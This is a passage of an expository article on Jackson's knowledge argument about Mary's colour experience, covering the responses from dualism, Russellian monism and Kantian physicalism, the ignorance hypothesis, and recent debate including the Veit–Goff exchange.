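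The argument therefore threatens any reductive dualism, which explains experiences by simpler mental ingredients, as physics explains the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules. The neuroscientist John Eccles held such a view. He thought a mental event consists of millions of units he called psychons. Nonreductive dualists believe that experiences are basic, so on their view there is no science of simpler mental ingredients for Mark to study. Robinson similarly defended a mental substance that is not made of anything, and said the knowledge argument is irrelevant to it.

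A reductive dualist may answer that Mark could not learn everything about X without seeing colours. Nagasawa replies that a physicalist can then say that Mary could not learn everything physical in her room. He claims only that the knowledge argument gives no reason to prefer reductive dualism to physicalism, not that it is sound.

Nonreductive dualism avoids Mark's problem by offering no explanation that he could learn. Dualists will defend this by saying that every theory has to treat something as basic. But the nonreductive version that survives will disappoint anyone who turned to dualism for a better explanation of experience than physics can give.

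Even dualists who treat the qualities of experience as basic may face a similar difficulty. Some of them think that physical facts and facts about qualities such as colours settle everything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradford Saad argues that a Mary who knew all these facts still could not work out all the truths about people's awareness of the qualities.

Churchland also complained that Jackson's argument would make any scientific account of sensory experience impossible. Crane answers that this does not follow. If he is right about Mary, scientists could give a full account of how the senses work, and someone could learn all of it without knowing what it is like to see. We do not usually think a theory of digestion is incomplete because it does not feed anyone. But digesting something is not a way of knowing about it, so the comparison helps only if scientists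 were not trying to provide the kind of knowledge Mary lacks.

### Structure and inner nature

In *The Matter of Consciousness*, Alter draws a stronger conclusion than Crane or Howell. He argues that the knowledge argument refutes all standard versions of physicalism and that, with some further assumptions, it leads to Russellian monism.

Alter begins with physical information, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes to be structural. This means that one can express it completely with words for logic, mathematics, laws of nature and perhaps space and time. The rules of chess specify how a knight moves and captures, but not whether it is made of wood or ivory. On Alter's view, physics similarly describes how charged particles attract and repel one another, but not what it is about them that makes them do this.

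Chalmers used the same idea in an argument that Alter defends:

1. Every physical truth is about structure alone.
2. Someone who reasons from truths of this kind can reach only more truths of the same kind.
3. Some truths about consciousness are not about structure alone.
4. Therefore, nobody can deduce those truths from the physical ones.

The story of Mary supports the third step. She knows everything about the structure of colour vision, including how every shade relates to every other, and she still seems not to know what red is like. Jackson would reject this step because, on his later view, Mary's experience represents a position in a space of colours, and such a position is structural. Stoljar divides the argument into several versions and argues that none of them succeeds.

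Someone who accepts the argument can become a dualist and add consciousness to the physical world, but a Russellian monist thinks consciousness was already there. YHouse's summary of a talk by Alter explains the idea using solidity. To call something solid is partly to say what it does, for example that it doesn't take the shape of its container. It behaves this way because its molecules form a certain kind of lattice, which is the property underlying the disposition. Russellian monists believe that mass and charge are also dispositions, with underlying properties they call quiddities, and that these quiddities make up consciousness. In *What is Russellian Monism?*, Alter and Nagasawa describe the view as filling a gap in the picture of nature that physics gives us.

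This would explain why Mary does not learn what red is like from her lectures, which describe what her brain does but not its inner nature. It would also avoid the epiphenomenalism that led Jackson to abandon dualism. If consciousness is part of what makes charged particles behave as they do, it has effects everywhere, and physical events still have only physical causes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Current Controversies in Philosophy of Mind* gives these as two reasons for the current interest in the view.

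Quiddities may themselves be experiences, in which case electrons have some form of consciousness. Many people find this incredible, so some Russellian monists say instead that quiddities are "protophenomenal", not experiences themselves but properties that together make up experiences. Nagasawa argues that this version faces the same objection as reductive dualism. If Mark learns the complete science of protophenomenal properties, including how they combine, and still does not know what red is like, the knowledge argument refutes this view along with physicalism. Chalmers, who once preferred this option, would then have to give up either the view or the argument.

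Chalmers could reply that nobody can learn about protophenomenal properties from lectures. Nagasawa asks why not, if they are not experiences. It is unclear how seeing a tomato would help someone understand a property that does not feel like anything. A Russellian monist can answer that lectures convey only structure, so Mark will miss the nature of the properties whether or not they are experiences. This answer fits Alter's account of lectures, but it gives no positive account of what Mark would be missing.

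Russellian monism might also count as a kind of physicalism. In *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*, Alter and Coleman cite Stoljar, Derk Pereboom and Coleman for physicalist versions of the theory. If quiddities underlie mass and charge and are not themselves mental, there is some reason to call them physical. Alter's conclusion is therefore narrower than Jackson's in 1982. Alter claims to refute the view that what objective science reveals is enough to account for consciousness, and a physicalist could agree with him.

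### Kantian physicalism

Jackson accepts that the world may have many properties we cannot discover, because they never affect us or affect us only in ways that never mattered for our survival. He called this position "Kantian physicalism", after Immanuel Kant, who argued that we cannot know things as they are in themselves. Jackson told Garvey that he still had some sympathy with the humility of his 1982 story about the sea slugs.

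A Kantian physicalist adds that the unknown properties make no difference to our minds. Jackson cited "Ramseyan Humility", in which David Lewis suggests that we could never know about certain properties because swapping them would change nothing at the level where we interact with the world. For comparison, Jackson imagined a copy of our world made of antimatter. Neither we nor our duplicates could tell which world we were in. The philosopher W. V. Quine, or his double, would write "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" in both, and the same number of people would agree with it. Jackson thought that in any physical copy of our world, a patient without anaesthetic would scream just as loudly and be in just as much pain.

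A Russellian monist can agree about Quine and about the screaming, because these are things that people do. But she holds that whether it would hurt as much depends on the inner nature of the patient's brain. Jackson's examples do not settle this, and he gave Garvey no further argument on this point.

He could argue as he did against epiphenomenalism. If the patient would believe that he was in agony whatever the inner nature of his brain, then that nature does not seem to explain his belief. The Russellian monist can reply that the steel in a bridge holds it up, even though an engineer could replace it with another material that was just as strong. In the same way, she will say, consciousness moves the patient to scream in our world, even though something else could have done the same job.

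This is a good answer to the charge that consciousness would be idle, but a weaker one to the worry about knowledge. A man whose brain had some other inner nature would say that he knew what pain was like, with the same confidence and for the same physical reasons as we do. The Russellian monist must say that we know and he does not, though neither he nor we could point to anything in our reasoning that makes the difference. The monist may appeal to acquaintance, as dualists do. Jackson avoids the problem by denying that inner natures matter, but he has to show that Mary could work out what seeing red is like from structure alone.

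### Are we ignorant of the relevant facts?

Stoljar suggests that the properties we don't know about may include those that explain experience, whereas Jackson thinks they are irrelevant to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar defends this ignorance hypothesis mainly by describing similar thought experiments.

People have sometimes underestimated what physics could explain. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could not have been shining for as long as many geologists believed the Earth had existed. He reasoned well from the energy sources he knew about, but nobody had yet discovered nuclear reactions. If someone had asked him to imagine a scientist who knew all of physics, he would have pictured a person who knew a great deal of the physics of his own day.

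The ignorance hypothesis would suit an a priori physicalist. Jackson could have used it to keep his view that Mary can deduce what red is like, without having to explain how. He turned to representationalism because he wanted a fuller answer. Anyone who finds his representationalism unconvincing can still fall back on the hypothesis.

A dualist will object that it does not matter which facts we lack. Lewis remarked that, on the original intuition, no lessons of any kind could help Mary, not only physics lessons. If he was right, lessons about undiscovered physical facts would not help her either. Stoljar could answer that some of these facts may be impossible to teach in lessons. In that case, Mary does not know everything physical while she is in her room, so the first premise of the knowledge argument is false. This answer brings the hypothesis close to the physicalist kind of Russellian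 monism, on which the missing facts concern the inner nature of physical things.

McClelland's dilemma starts from the same hypothesis. He thinks the knowledge argument is indefensible if its supporters can't explain why a completed science would leave experience out, and redundant if they can.

Alter's appeal to structure looks like the sort of reason McClelland asks for. If every physical truth is structural, including those nobody has discovered, it does not matter that our physics is incomplete. Mary's story is still useful, because the argument from structure also requires the premise that some truths about consciousness are not structural, and her story is among the best evidence for it. McClelland's dilemma is more effective against Jackson's original argument, in which he assumed very little about what a future physics might contain. He wrote only that Mary knows everything in completed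 physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and none of us knows what those would include.

### What philosophers now think

Few contemporary philosophers defend dualism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020 asked philosophers about physicalism, but we can learn very little about Jackson's influence from their answers. He announced his change of mind more than ten years before the first survey, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. A physicalist might also agree with Crane that the knowledge argument is sound, while an opponent of physicalism might reject it and rely on a different argument. It is also unclear how a Russellian monist should answer a question about physicalism.

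Philosophers continue to work on the argument and still disagree about it. *The Knowledge Argument* (Cambridge University Press, 2019), a collection of new essays edited by Coleman, includes Jackson's defence of his representationalist answer and McClelland's presentation of his dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two chapters use the argument as a model for new arguments. In one, Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that knowing how pain feels lets us explain why people avoid it, and that this explanation differs from any that physics could give. She concludes that facts about experience are distinct from physical facts. Her view of pain is almost the reverse of Jackson's in 1982, when he held that the hurtfulness of pain does not make anyone avoid it.

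In Howell's chapter, an investigator who has to find out whether robots can be conscious discovers that he is a robot himself. Howell thinks this story, like Mary's, reveals a limit to objective description. An objective account leaves out what experiences are like and also the subject who has them.

Philosophers have also carried on the dispute online. In February 2026 the philosopher Walter Veit published an essay, "Will Science Ever Explain Consciousness?", in reply to Goff, who as a panpsychist believes that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. Goff answered in the comments, and they argued for five days. Veit published the exchange that December in *My Debate With Philip Goff* (2026).

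Goff said his case has two parts, one about what we know of consciousness "from the inside" and the other about how physical science explains things. He denied thinking that introspection is infallible or that it reveals the nature of consciousness in every creature. He then asked Veit about a neuroscientist who has been blind from birth. She will never know what it is like to see red, and Goff suggested that third-person science cannot discover this aspect of the experience.

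Goff's neuroscientist is in much the same position as Russell's blind man. Crane and Howell could accept what Goff says about her without accepting panpsychism. Jackson would ask Goff to show that she could not deduce what red is like, no matter how much she knew. Veit wrote that neither side had really won, but that he and Goff had come to understand each other's views better.
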